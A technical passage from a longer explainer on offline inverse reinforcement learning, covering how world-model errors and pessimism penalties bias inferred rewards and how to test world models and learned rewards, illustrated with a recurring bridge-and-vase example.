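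Like these scores, the guarantee is about policies. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and there is enough data, the inferred reward explains the demonstrations nearly as well as the best-fitting reward does. If the best-fitting reward reproduces the expert's policy exactly, the predicted choices are also close to the expert's in KL divergence. But that reward is the best fit only within the learned model, with the penalty included, and it can be far from the true reward. For example, a cost of 190 combined with a risk of 2% predicts Alice's choices perfectly.

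Zeng and colleagues also tested the reward itself. They used the reward inferred with the expert mixture to score the recordings of a controller's training, then trained a new policy on those scores with MOPO. This policy did about as well as one from direct inference on those recordings. The reward had therefore captured something useful about the task, although the robot and its physics were the same in both datasets.

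### CLARE

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, build the caution into the reward. Their method also uses expert recordings together with lower-quality ones, and it begins by marking every recorded step as familiar or uncertain, according to whether MOPO's error estimate is below a chosen threshold. It then repeats two operations:

1. Update the reward. Lower it for whatever the current policy does in simulation, and raise it for the expert's familiar steps. The expert's uncertain steps get no weight. Their share goes equally to all familiar steps, whoever took them.
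2. Improve the policy for a few rounds on the new reward, inside the learned model.

Yue and colleagues derived these weights by minimising a bound on how much less reward the policy gets per step than the expert. The bound adds three terms. The first is the model's error along the policy's simulated path, multiplied by $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The other two measure how far the policy is from the recorded expert behaviour and how far the recordings are from the expert's real behaviour. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the multiplier is 198. Rewards between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 2, so the bound is informative only if the model misplaces less than about 1% of the probability on average.

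With 10,000 recorded steps, CLARE scored highest of six methods in 11 of 12 settings. Its lead was largest when half the steps came from random behaviour. In that case, it scored 2,874 on Walker, compared with 257 for the next best method. But given only expert steps on HalfCheetah, it scored 4,975, less than half the expert's average of 10,749.

CLARE did much worse in Zeng and colleagues' comparison, scoring below 850 on HalfCheetah with all three datasets. They explain that the other recordings far outnumbered the expert's, so CLARE learned to match the whole collection. In Yue and colleagues' tests, expert steps made up at least half of the data. The explanations for the good and bad scores are both consistent with the weighting, which lets other people's familiar steps directly influence the reward.

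Surprisingly, Yue and colleagues found that training a policy in the real simulator was more stable with the learned reward than with the true one. They attribute this to the conservatism built into the learned reward. The stability is useful for training a robot, but the conservatism means that the reward reflects both what the expert wanted and where the robot had too little data.

### How a penalty biases the inferred goal

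The main objection to a penalty inside reward inference is that it makes the simulated person avoid places the robot hasn't seen, even though the real person may know them well.

Suppose the robot has the right risk for the bridge, 20%, but has seen so few crossings that it charges a penalty of $\lambda u$ for using it. Alice still favours the road with log-odds of 2. In the style of Offline ML-IRL, the robot looks for the cost of falling $F'$ that satisfies

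$$8 - \bigl[0.8\times10 - 0.2F' - \lambda u\bigr] = 2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad F' = 10 - 5\lambda u.$$

Without a penalty, the robot infers the correct cost of 10. With a penalty of 1, it infers a cost of 5, because it attributes part of Alice's reluctance to unfamiliarity. With a penalty of 3, it infers a cost of −5, as if she enjoyed falling in. The robot can make the same mistake about the vase. If nobody has recorded a collision with the vase, a penalty on the straight route may explain the whole detour, leaving no evidence that Alice cares about the vase.

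The robot's advice remains correct as long as it applies the same penalty when it plans. With $F' = -5$, it values the bridge at $8 + 1 - 3 = 6$, as Alice does. But the penalty could fall to zero after the robot watches hundreds of other people cross. If it keeps the old reward, it then values the bridge at 9 and the road at 8, and sends her across, so its advice gets worse even though its model of the bridge has improved. To avoid this, the robot would have to infer the reward again whenever it retrains its model.

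Even unlimited data wouldn't remove the bias under the error estimate that MOPO uses in practice. That estimate is the largest predicted standard deviation, which includes real randomness. The outcome of a crossing stays random however many crossings the robot has seen, so the penalty that causes the bias would remain.

CLARE can err in the opposite direction. If it marks Alice's crossings as uncertain, it discards them and attributes to her more of the familiar behaviour on the road, so she seems to avoid the bridge more than she does. The direction in which a cautious method distorts the reward therefore depends on where it applies the caution.

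Zeng and colleagues include the penalty because, without it, the simulated person might exploit a flaw in the model, such as a nonexistent gap in a wall, and the robot would have to invent a reason why the real Alice never walks through it. Their coverage result partly answers the objection, since a model trained on plenty of relevant data has fairly little uncertainty about what the person does, and the penalty on those actions can be small. The penalty can still be large on options she rejects, such as the vase.

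Wei and colleagues assume the worst about the dynamics outside the data, which avoids the need to design a penalty. This assumption can cause much the same bias. If the model predicts that the straight route leads somewhere terrible, the robot can attribute Alice's avoidance of it to that outcome rather than to the vase. It would be cleaner for the robot to apply this caution only when choosing its own actions, and to interpret Alice's actions using the best available account of what she believes. The robot would then need some other protection against errors in that account.

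### Preparing for a worse world

Viano and colleagues protect the learner with an opponent. In their robust version of maximum causal entropy IRL, the learner's policy controls each step with probability $\alpha$, and an opponent that picks the worst available action controls it with probability $1-\alpha$. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Calculate how often the learner and the opponent together visit each state.
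2. Adjust the rewards to bring these frequencies closer to the expert's.
3. Solve the game between learner and opponent again under the new rewards.

At the end, it keeps the learner's policy and drops the opponent. In the small example from the analysis of their bound, the standard method makes the learner choose the bad state on purpose to match the expert's failures. An opponent of the right strength produces those failures instead, so the learner always chooses the good action and loses nothing.

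The general guarantee is weaker than the standard method's. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the upper bound on lost performance rises from $90d$ to $90d + 200(1-\alpha)$, which is $190d$ at the recommended strength of $1-\alpha = d/2$.

In the gridworlds where the standard method did worse as the mismatch grew, the robust method stayed close to the best possible performance. However, the main comparison used the best of four opponent strengths, while someone with a real robot would have to choose the strength in advance from a rough estimate of the mismatch. If the opponent is too weak, the learner still does worse as the mismatch grows, and making it too strong slightly lowers performance. When the expert's world was hardly noisier than the learner's, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one.

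An opponent can also use only moves that exist in the robot's model, so it can't help in the earlier case where the predicted risk was too low for any simulated Alice to fall as often as the real one. As with the penalty, the experiments measured the policy, not how close the inferred reward was to the true one.

### Inference without a transition model

Some methods never predict the next state. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, work in a tradition from economics called *dynamic discrete choice*, which uses the same equations as maximum-entropy IRL. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, trains two neural networks on the recorded steps. One estimates the long-run value $Q(s,a)$ of each action. The other, $\zeta(s,a)$, estimates the average value of the state that follows, by regression on the states that really did follow. The reward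 is then

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\zeta(s,a).$$

Predicting one number is much easier than predicting a whole state. But $\zeta$ still depends on which states the actions lead to, and there may be too little data to estimate it well.

GLADIUS relies on other assumptions instead of a transition model. The person must be Boltzmann-rational, and the networks must be able to represent her true values. Most importantly, every state needs an *anchor action* whose reward the analyst already knows. In the room with 200 states, these anchors would supply the 200 numbers that Alice's behaviour doesn't determine. If the analyst invents the anchor rewards, the result will still explain her choices, but it won't be her own reward function.

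Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on a standard problem in which a simulated manager decides when to replace bus engines. Maintenance costs rise with mileage, and a new engine costs 5. The rewards GLADIUS inferred had an average error of 3.4% with records of 50 buses and 0.12% with 5,000. Two methods that were given the exact transition probabilities and the form of the reward had errors of 3.6% with 50 buses and about 0.4% with 5,000. IQ-Learn, a popular method for copying experts, had errors above 110% throughout; a method can copy experts well without inferring the right reward.

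GLADIUS's advantage over the better-informed methods comes partly from where the test measured error, since nearly all recorded buses had low mileage. In an example with 1,000 buses, none reached a mileage of 10 before replacement. GLADIUS estimated the reward for maintenance at that mileage as −9.4, while the other two methods estimated about −10.1 and the true value was −10. GLADIUS's main strength is that it can handle states with many variables. When the researchers added 100 irrelevant variables, which would make a full transition table impossible, its error rose only to about 11%.

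In the bridge example, such a method could use the road, with its known reward of 8, as the anchor and infer from Alice's log-odds that crossing is worth 6, without an estimate of the risk. But it can't determine how much of the 6 reflects a dislike of cold water, so if someone repairs the bridge, it can't infer that crossing is now worth 10. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that predicting behaviour in a changed world requires a transition model.

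Comparing policies in the same environment doesn't require knowing the person's reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that the logarithm of her choice probabilities can replace it. For Alice, these logarithms are −0.13 for the road and −2.13 for the bridge. They differ by 2, which is also the real difference in value.

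In longer tasks, calculating a policy's value still requires the transition function. van der Laan and colleagues correct their estimates for errors in the learned choice probabilities and transitions. This gives valid confidence intervals if, among other assumptions, every action's probability is above some fixed minimum. Collisions with the vase are so rare that this minimum would have to be tiny.

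### Keeping several candidates

A robot that can't tell which model is right can still infer rewards without choosing one. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, consider all the transition functions that agree with the recordings and differ only in the effects of actions that nobody recorded. They define an inner set of rewards that make the person's behaviour optimal under *every* such function, and an outer set of rewards that do so under *at least one*. If the person acts optimally, the outer set contains the true reward.

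Suppose the recordings don't show what happens on the vase's square. A dislike of broken vases explains Alice's detour if the vase would break, but not if it would survive, so this reward is in the outer set and not the inner one. The inner set contains a reward of 0 for everything Alice did and −1 for everything else, which fits any dynamics but doesn't explain why she acted as she did. Restricting the robot to rewards it can be sure of may therefore exclude her real goal.

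Their algorithm PIRLO estimates both sets from limited data. With high probability, every reward in the estimated inner set explains the behaviour, and the estimated outer set contains every reward that does. PIRLO can also check efficiently whether a proposed reward belongs to either set. Its pessimism differs from a penalty on unfamiliar states because uncertainty enlarges the outer set instead of shifting a single answer. The analysis assumes that the person acts optimally and always acts the same way in the same state. Lazzati and colleagues also prove a negative result for when the only recordings are of that person, so the robot also needs data from more varied behaviour.

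An ensemble gives a rougher version of the same idea, with one reward inferred from each member. In the previous section, the five estimates of the bridge's risk led to inferred penalties for falling of about 190, 70, 10, 3 and −1. Suppose Alice reaches another bridge, with the same rewards but a known risk. If the risk is 50%, the road is better under all five candidates, so the robot can recommend it without asking. If the risk is 5%, the road is better under the first two candidates and the bridge is better under the other three, so the robot should ask her how much she minds falling in.

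The robot would also learn about the world model from her answer. Her choices at the old bridge imply that the product $p'(10+F')$ is 4, so if she says the cost is 10, she must have been acting on a risk of 20%. The robot would still need other evidence to find out whether her belief about the risk is right.

Asking the human is often better than assuming the worst across all candidate reward functions. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes a case where two possible answers to a question each get a reward of 0 from some reward function that fits the data. Scoring each answer by its lowest reward gives both a 0, so this cautious rule can't identify the good one. A robot in that position knows that one of the two answers is good and could find out which by asking a single question.

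Pace and colleagues come close to a full version of this approach. Their method infers the reward from people's comparisons of imagined clips, so the robot doesn't have to explain anyone's behaviour as planning under a penalty. The method is pessimistic about both the transition model and the reward model, but only when evaluating policies to choose between them, so the pessimism doesn't bias the inferred reward as it did on the bridge.

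Keeping several candidate models protects the robot only if at least one is roughly right. If they all share an error, as they might after a dry summer, they will agree and the robot will not ask.

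## Testing the world model and the inferred reward

To find an error that all the candidate models share, an engineer has to compare their predictions with other evidence, such as new recordings, an experiment or the person's own answers. Testing the world model first makes sense because a strange-looking reward is hard to interpret when nobody knows whether the model behind it is sound.

### Comparing rollouts with recordings

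The basic test uses recordings held out from training. The engineer starts the model from a recorded state, feeds in the actions that followed, and compares the predicted states with the recorded ones after 1 step, 5 steps, 20 steps and so on, up to the horizon that the reward inference will use. Very little happens in a single step, so even a poor model can look accurate after one. Dividing each error by the error of a forecast in which nothing moves helps correct for this.

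Testing a world model at one horizon isn't enough. *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models* (2026) compares two video models of robot manipulation at five horizons between 8 and 64 frames. The gap between the models was small in short rollouts and widened in longer ones. By frame 64 on one dataset, the image error was 0.159 for one model and 0.106 for the other.

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, compared one-step accuracy with success in planning while reproducing LeWorldModel, a world model that predicts compressed representations of images. The task takes place in TwoRoom, a simulated arena of two rooms joined by a door, where a planner uses the model to steer a dot to a goal. Singh tested the released model and two independently trained versions on the same 50 episodes. A one-step error of 1 would be no better than assuming that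 nothing moves:

| Model | One-step error | Goal 25 frames away, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames away, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames away, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's first version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released model | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

Success rose with one-step accuracy for near goals, but for far goals the least accurate model was easily the best, even though its error was seven times that of the most accurate model. The other two models overshot, and after 50 steps they were farther from the goal on average than random actions would have left them.

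These results come from one task, with one random seed per model. The differences at near goals are too small to be sure of with 50 episodes. The least accurate model also received only one past frame at a time, while the others received three, so something other than accuracy may explain the reversal.

A planner can also fail with a perfect model. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) gave a planner the real simulator instead of a learned model on sixteen simulated robot-arm tasks. The planner looked five steps ahead. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was 5 steps away, but only 41% of the time when the target was 20 steps away. With a learned model, it succeeded 40% of the time at 20 steps. Singh's planner looked 25 frames ahead, so the far goals were well beyond its rollouts. The reversal may therefore depend more on how the planner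 scored unfinished routes than on how well the models predicted. An engineer who wants a model for goal inference should measure the error of long rollouts directly, since neither one-step error nor planning success is a reliable substitute.

The test itself can be faulty. Singh found that the released model reached 84% of goals under the settings in its code repository and 14% under the settings in the appendix of its paper. In one of Singh's own models, a layer that rescales the network's internal signals used outdated statistics during testing, which inflated the held-out error about 300-fold. Earlier tests had used a simplified drawing of the arena that looked right to a person but was very different from the model's training images, and the planning results were worthless. Singh now measures how far the test images are from the nearest training images before reporting any success rate,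 and recommends checking that a new test reproduces a known result for someone else's released model.

### Testing the options people turn down

Recordings of Alice test the model only where she goes. A model in which vases never break makes no mistakes on these recordings, but it would lead the robot to misread her detour around the vase. The test data therefore need to include the options people reject as well as the ones they take. The error needs to be measured separately for each group, because an average over both would hide the error about the vase.

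Somebody usually has to create the data on declined options deliberately, for example by knocking over a cheap vase or sending a weighted dummy across the bridge. A few trials can expose a large error. If the model puts the risk of a fall at 2% and the true risk is 20%, 14 crossings will produce at least two falls about 80% of the time. If the model were right, that would happen only 3% of the time. Small risks take many more trials to measure. Distinguishing a 2% risk from a 1% risk, which changes the inferred penalty from 190 to 390, takes roughly 800 crossings.

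In their main test, Alrasheed and colleagues also compared chosen actions with alternatives. They had the model simulate the next few actions of an expert demonstration and 100 random action sequences. They checked whether the expert's sequence came closer to a target, a later state in the demonstration, than at least 90% of the random ones. With five-step rollouts, the expert's sequence passed for targets up to five or ten steps away, depending on how the model encoded images, but the tasks took between 16 and 53 steps. A predictor 81 times larger did no better. Extending the rollout as far as the target made the ranking reliable to at least 20 steps.

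The results of this test depend on which alternatives the expert's actions are compared with. When the rollout reached the target, all five image encoders ranked the expert almost perfectly against random actions. The encoders differed only when the alternatives were slightly altered versions of the expert's actions. Most random actions are poor, and a person rarely considers them. For goal inference, the useful comparisons are with routes that Alice could plausibly have taken.

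An easier test checks whether the model's predictions depend on actions, since a video model can produce a plausible continuation that has nothing to do with what the robot does. *ActSWM* (2026), a study of world models for Minecraft, runs the model once with the recorded actions and once with all actions set to zero, then compares the two predictions after 31 steps. If they are nearly the same, the model can't be used to explain why anyone chose one action over another. A large difference shows that the model responds to actions, but not that it responds correctly. To check that, an engineer has to try different actions from the same starting state and compare the predicted differences with the real ones. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues recommend such comparisons but find no established protocol for testing whether a model ranks candidate plans correctly.

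### Long-horizon benchmarks

Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldOracle*, tested video models against real events. They recorded robots and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening drawers for about two minutes at a time, and about 40% of the attempts failed. Each model received the first image and the complete sequence of actions and had to predict what happened. The score combines whether each attempt ended as it really did, whether the arms and objects were in the right places, and whether they looked right. These are the scores out of 100 on one of the robots:

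| Model | First 30 seconds | Whole recording |
|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 54.0 | 26.6 |
| DreamDojo | 50.6 | 27.1 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.6 | 30.4 |
| IRASim | 49.2 | 35.0 |

Every model got worse, and the order of the bottom four reversed completely. Some of the gaps are within the margin of error, but IRASim's lead over the other three on the whole recording exceeds it. GE-Sim's large lead is partly due to its training on an earlier robot from the same manufacturer. On a different robot, its lead over the next best model in the first 30 seconds shrank from 19.9 points to 6.8.

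The failed attempts make this benchmark particularly relevant to goal inference. In one example, the real gripper missed a piece of fruit, but the model showed it picking the fruit up. If Alice left a heavy pot on a high shelf because she would probably drop it, a robot with such a model might expect her to get it down safely and conclude that she doesn't want it. A model could follow the arm correctly and still get the outcome wrong. Over whole recordings, GE-Sim scored 73.5 for the positions of arms and objects but only 60.3 for the outcomes of the attempts.

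*World Reasoning Arena* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the same sequence of nine instructions. The video's consistency score fell for every model, in the worst case from about 90% to 30%. It fell least for PAN, which the same team built. PAN also helped a planning agent most, raising its success rate on 15 household tasks by 26.7 percentage points, while one version of Cosmos made no difference. The consistency score measures whether the video's content and style stay consistent, so a model can do well on it and still predict the wrong outcome.

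These benchmarks need recordings or judges. *WorldCycle* needs neither, because it moves the camera along a path that returns to its starting point, so any difference between the first and last images is the model's error. Repeating the cycle shows how the error grows. One existing model was about five times less accurate on combined actions, such as moving forward while turning, than on simple movements. But the test misses errors that cancel out over the cycle. A model that doubles every movement still ends at the starting point, as does a model in which nothing moves. The test also works only for reversible actions, so it can't cover actions such as breaking a vase.

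### Running the model backwards and forwards

After testing the model, the engineer can check how well it fits the person's behaviour. When the robot infers goals from a single state, the engineer can simulate backward from that state, then forward again with the same actions, and see whether the two paths agree.

A disagreement shows that at least one of the models is wrong, but agreement proves little. Suppose the robot believes that Alice's room loses 40% of its warmth every hour, when it really loses half. If the forward and backward models share this error, they are exact inverses:

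$$\hat s_{t+1} = 0.6\,\hat s_t + a_t, \qquad \hat s_t = \frac{\hat s_{t+1} - a_t}{0.6}.$$

The room is at 20 degrees and the heater has been adding 10 degrees an hour. The robot estimates that the room was at about 2 degrees three steps ago. Running the model forward three steps from that estimate gives exactly 20 degrees, which matches the current temperature. But the estimate is wrong, because the room was at 20 degrees the whole time.

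Simulating forward from an imagined past can fail to reveal a large error in it, even when the forward model is correct. In the earlier example, a thermometer error of 0.1 degrees led to an imagined past temperature of 122 degrees. Simulating forward from there gives 20.1, which looks like a good match. A better test compares the imagined past with a recorded one, using other occasions when somebody logged the temperature all day.

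The check is even weaker when the reward was inferred with Deep RLSP, the method of Lindner and colleagues. The algorithm adjusts the reward to produce this kind of agreement, so agreement afterwards mostly shows that the algorithm has converged. For independent evidence, the engineer would have to hold out some final states from training and run the comparison on those.

### Why a good fit proves little

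Another common check is to infer the reward from some of a person's choices and use it to predict the rest. But on Alice's bridge, any predicted risk $p'$ fits her choices perfectly when combined with the inferred cost $F' = 4/p' - 10$. The robot values the bridge at 6 whatever risk it predicts, so testing it on held-out trips can't reveal the error. A poor fit would show that the model, the range of possible rewards or the account of how Alice chooses is wrong.

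Choices at a second bridge with a different risk can separate the explanations. Suppose the rewards are the same and both Alice and the robot know the second bridge's risk. The table shows how often each inferred cost implies that she will cross:

| Risk the robot predicted at the first bridge | Inferred cost of falling | First bridge | Second bridge, 5% risk | Second bridge, 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
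| 2% | 190 | 12% | 0.03% | almost never |
| 20% (correct) | 10 | 12% | 73% | 2% |
| 50% | −2 | 12% | 83% | 40% |

If the second bridge has a 5% risk, a few trips can rule out a cost of 190, but ruling out a cost of −2 with reasonable confidence takes around 80. If it has a 30% risk, only −2 is easy to rule out. An engineer who suspects errors in both directions needs both a safer bridge and a more dangerous one.

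The robot also has to know the second risk from somewhere other than the model under test. Suppose the model learned from a dry summer and puts every risk at a tenth of its true value. It predicts 2% for the first bridge and 0.5% for a second bridge whose real risk is 5%. With the inferred cost of 190, the second bridge is worth

$$0.995\times 10 - 0.005\times 190 = 9,$$

which is also its true value to Alice, $0.95\times 10 - 0.05\times 10$. The robot predicts her choices at both bridges perfectly and is still wrong about the cost by a factor of 19. In general, a second environment can't expose an error that scales all the relevant risks by the same factor. Sending a dummy across either bridge would.

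A change in the stakes can also distinguish the models. Suppose that on market days a safe crossing is worth 12 to Alice instead of 10, and the robot knows this. She then crosses on 40% of those days. The model with a 2% risk predicts 49%, and the model with a 50% risk predicts 27%. The three rates differ because the extra 2 matters only if she gets across. This test measures the risk Alice believes in, which the robot needs to interpret her choices. Distinguishing 40% from 49% would take more than 100 market days, though, and the robot has to know how much the market is worth to her.

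### Changing the model and inferring the reward again

Once the model and the fit have passed their tests, the engineer can test the reward itself. A simple test is to change the world model slightly, infer the reward again and measure how much the reward changes. The size of the changes to the model should be based on its errors on held-out rollouts. For rewards with many entries, the STARC distance is a better measure of the change in reward than the raw difference.

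On the bridge, the inferred cost changes at a rate of $-4/p'^2$, so the result depends strongly on where the model starts:

| Predicted risk | Inferred cost | Risk one point lower | Risk one point higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 190 | 390 | 123 |
| 20% (correct) | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| 50% | −2 | −1.8 | −2.2 |

The test clearly warns of a problem with the first model but not with the third, whose result has the wrong sign but hardly changes. Small changes show only whether the result is sensitive to errors of the size tried, and the third model would have to shift by more than ten points to change the sign.

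The engineer also needs to make the changes at the level where the model makes its errors. On the ten-plank bridge, a slip rate of 2.2% per plank gives the correct cost of 10. Changing that rate by half a percentage point in either direction gives costs of about 15 and 7, a wider range than a one-point change in the overall risk would suggest. Errors that vary independently from plank to plank would partly cancel, so the engineer should also try changing the slip rates of all the planks together, as wet weather would.

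### Choosing where to watch

A more demanding test is to infer a reward in one environment and use it in others with different dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lets the robot choose the environments in which it watches a person, so that the reward will transfer better. For instance, a laboratory might vary the friction of a table, which costs little compared with a skilled demonstrator's time.

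For each available environment $P$, the algorithm computes a matrix $H_P$ that describes how strongly the person's behaviour there would respond to small changes in each reward weight. Let $H$ be the sum of these matrices over the demonstrations so far. After a first phase in which it tries every environment in turn, the algorithm picks the one with the largest information gain,

$$\log\det(H + H_P) - \log\det H.$$

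This favours environments that reveal parts of the reward the robot has learned little about. The paper proves that the loss in the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. In a new environment, the robot may incur a further loss from parts of the reward that none of the available environments could reveal. Only a better set of environments, not more demonstrations, can reduce this further loss.

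In one experiment, a simulated expert acted in ten random environments with 20 states each. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers tested the learned reward under 1,000 new sets of dynamics and recorded the worst loss:

| How the robot chose environments | Ten equally varied environments | Ten unevenly varied environments |
|---|---|---|
| One environment throughout | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Each in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
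| By information, after a first phase | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| By information from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |

(The losses are multiplied by 100.) When the environments were equally varied, nearly all of the benefit came from using more than one. Choosing them carefully helped when some were nearly duplicates. In a second experiment with 100 small mazes, choosing mazes by information from the start worked as well with 20 demonstrations as going through them in turn did with 100. This method often picked mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that no reachable square was better than another.

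These were small simulated worlds with rewards that were weighted sums of known features, and the algorithm knew each environment's dynamics exactly. This last condition limits its use against model error. On the bridge, where the only unknown reward is $F$, the information that one trip provides about it is

$$q^2\,s\,(1-s),$$

where $q$ is the risk and $s$ is the probability that Alice takes the road. With her true cost of 10, this is largest at a risk of about 17%, and the original bridge provides about nine tenths of the maximum. An algorithm that trusts its 20% figure therefore has little reason to go elsewhere. To check whether the figure is right, the engineer should pick environments where the candidate models disagree about what Alice will do, such as the second bridges above.

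### Inspecting the reward

People can also check whether the inferred reward makes sense. A penalty of 190 stands out because it implies that Alice would take the long road to avoid any risk above 1%, and a penalty of −2 implies that she likes falling into the river. But a model that puts the risk at 10% gives a penalty of 30, which looks reasonable even though it is three times too high. People may also reject a correct reward because the preferences it describes are unusual. Someone who can't swim, for example, may dread the water as much as a penalty of 190 implies.

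Learned rewards are often neural networks, which have no single number to inspect. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied saliency methods, which show how strongly each part of an input affects the output. They found that learned rewards often relied on incidental features of the environment, much as the driving reward depended on grey and green. The methods also often highlighted changes in the reward that did not affect behaviour, which suggests that tools for interpreting policies may not suit rewards.

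Potential shaping is one source of such irrelevant changes. In the earlier café example, a reward of 99 for entering and a penalty of 100 for leaving look like an obsession with the café, but they cancel out at $\gamma = 0.99$. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) therefore transforms a reward into a simpler equivalent before displaying it. In the paper's tests, the simplified rewards were often much easier to understand. If the reward depends on both the old state and the new one, adding or removing potential shaping leaves preferences unchanged under any dynamics, so the simplification is safe even when the world model is wrong, as long as the discount factor is right. The simplification makes a mistaken reward easier to read but does not correct it.

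### Asking the person

Alice can't be expected to know that falling costs her 10 on the robot's scale, but she can answer questions about choices. The engineer can work out which questions would separate the candidates. At a cost of $F$, the bridge is better than the road as long as the risk is below $2/(10+F)$:

| Inferred cost of falling | Highest acceptable risk | Would she cross at 2%? | Would she cross at 15%? |
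|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 1% | no | no |
| 10 | 10% | yes | no |
| −2 | 25% | yes | yes |

Two questions are enough if she answers carefully. Stating the risk in the question keeps her answer from depending on what the robot's model predicts for the old bridge. Showing her a model-generated video of the crossing would make her answer depend on those predictions again.

Her answers have errors too. She may find it hard to imagine a 2% risk, or say that she would cross and then hesitate at the water's edge. If her answers conflict with what the robot inferred, the engineer has to find out whether the model, her beliefs about the old bridge or her answers are wrong. Sending the dummy across the bridge shows whether the model is wrong, and asking her how often she thinks people fall in helps to check her beliefs.
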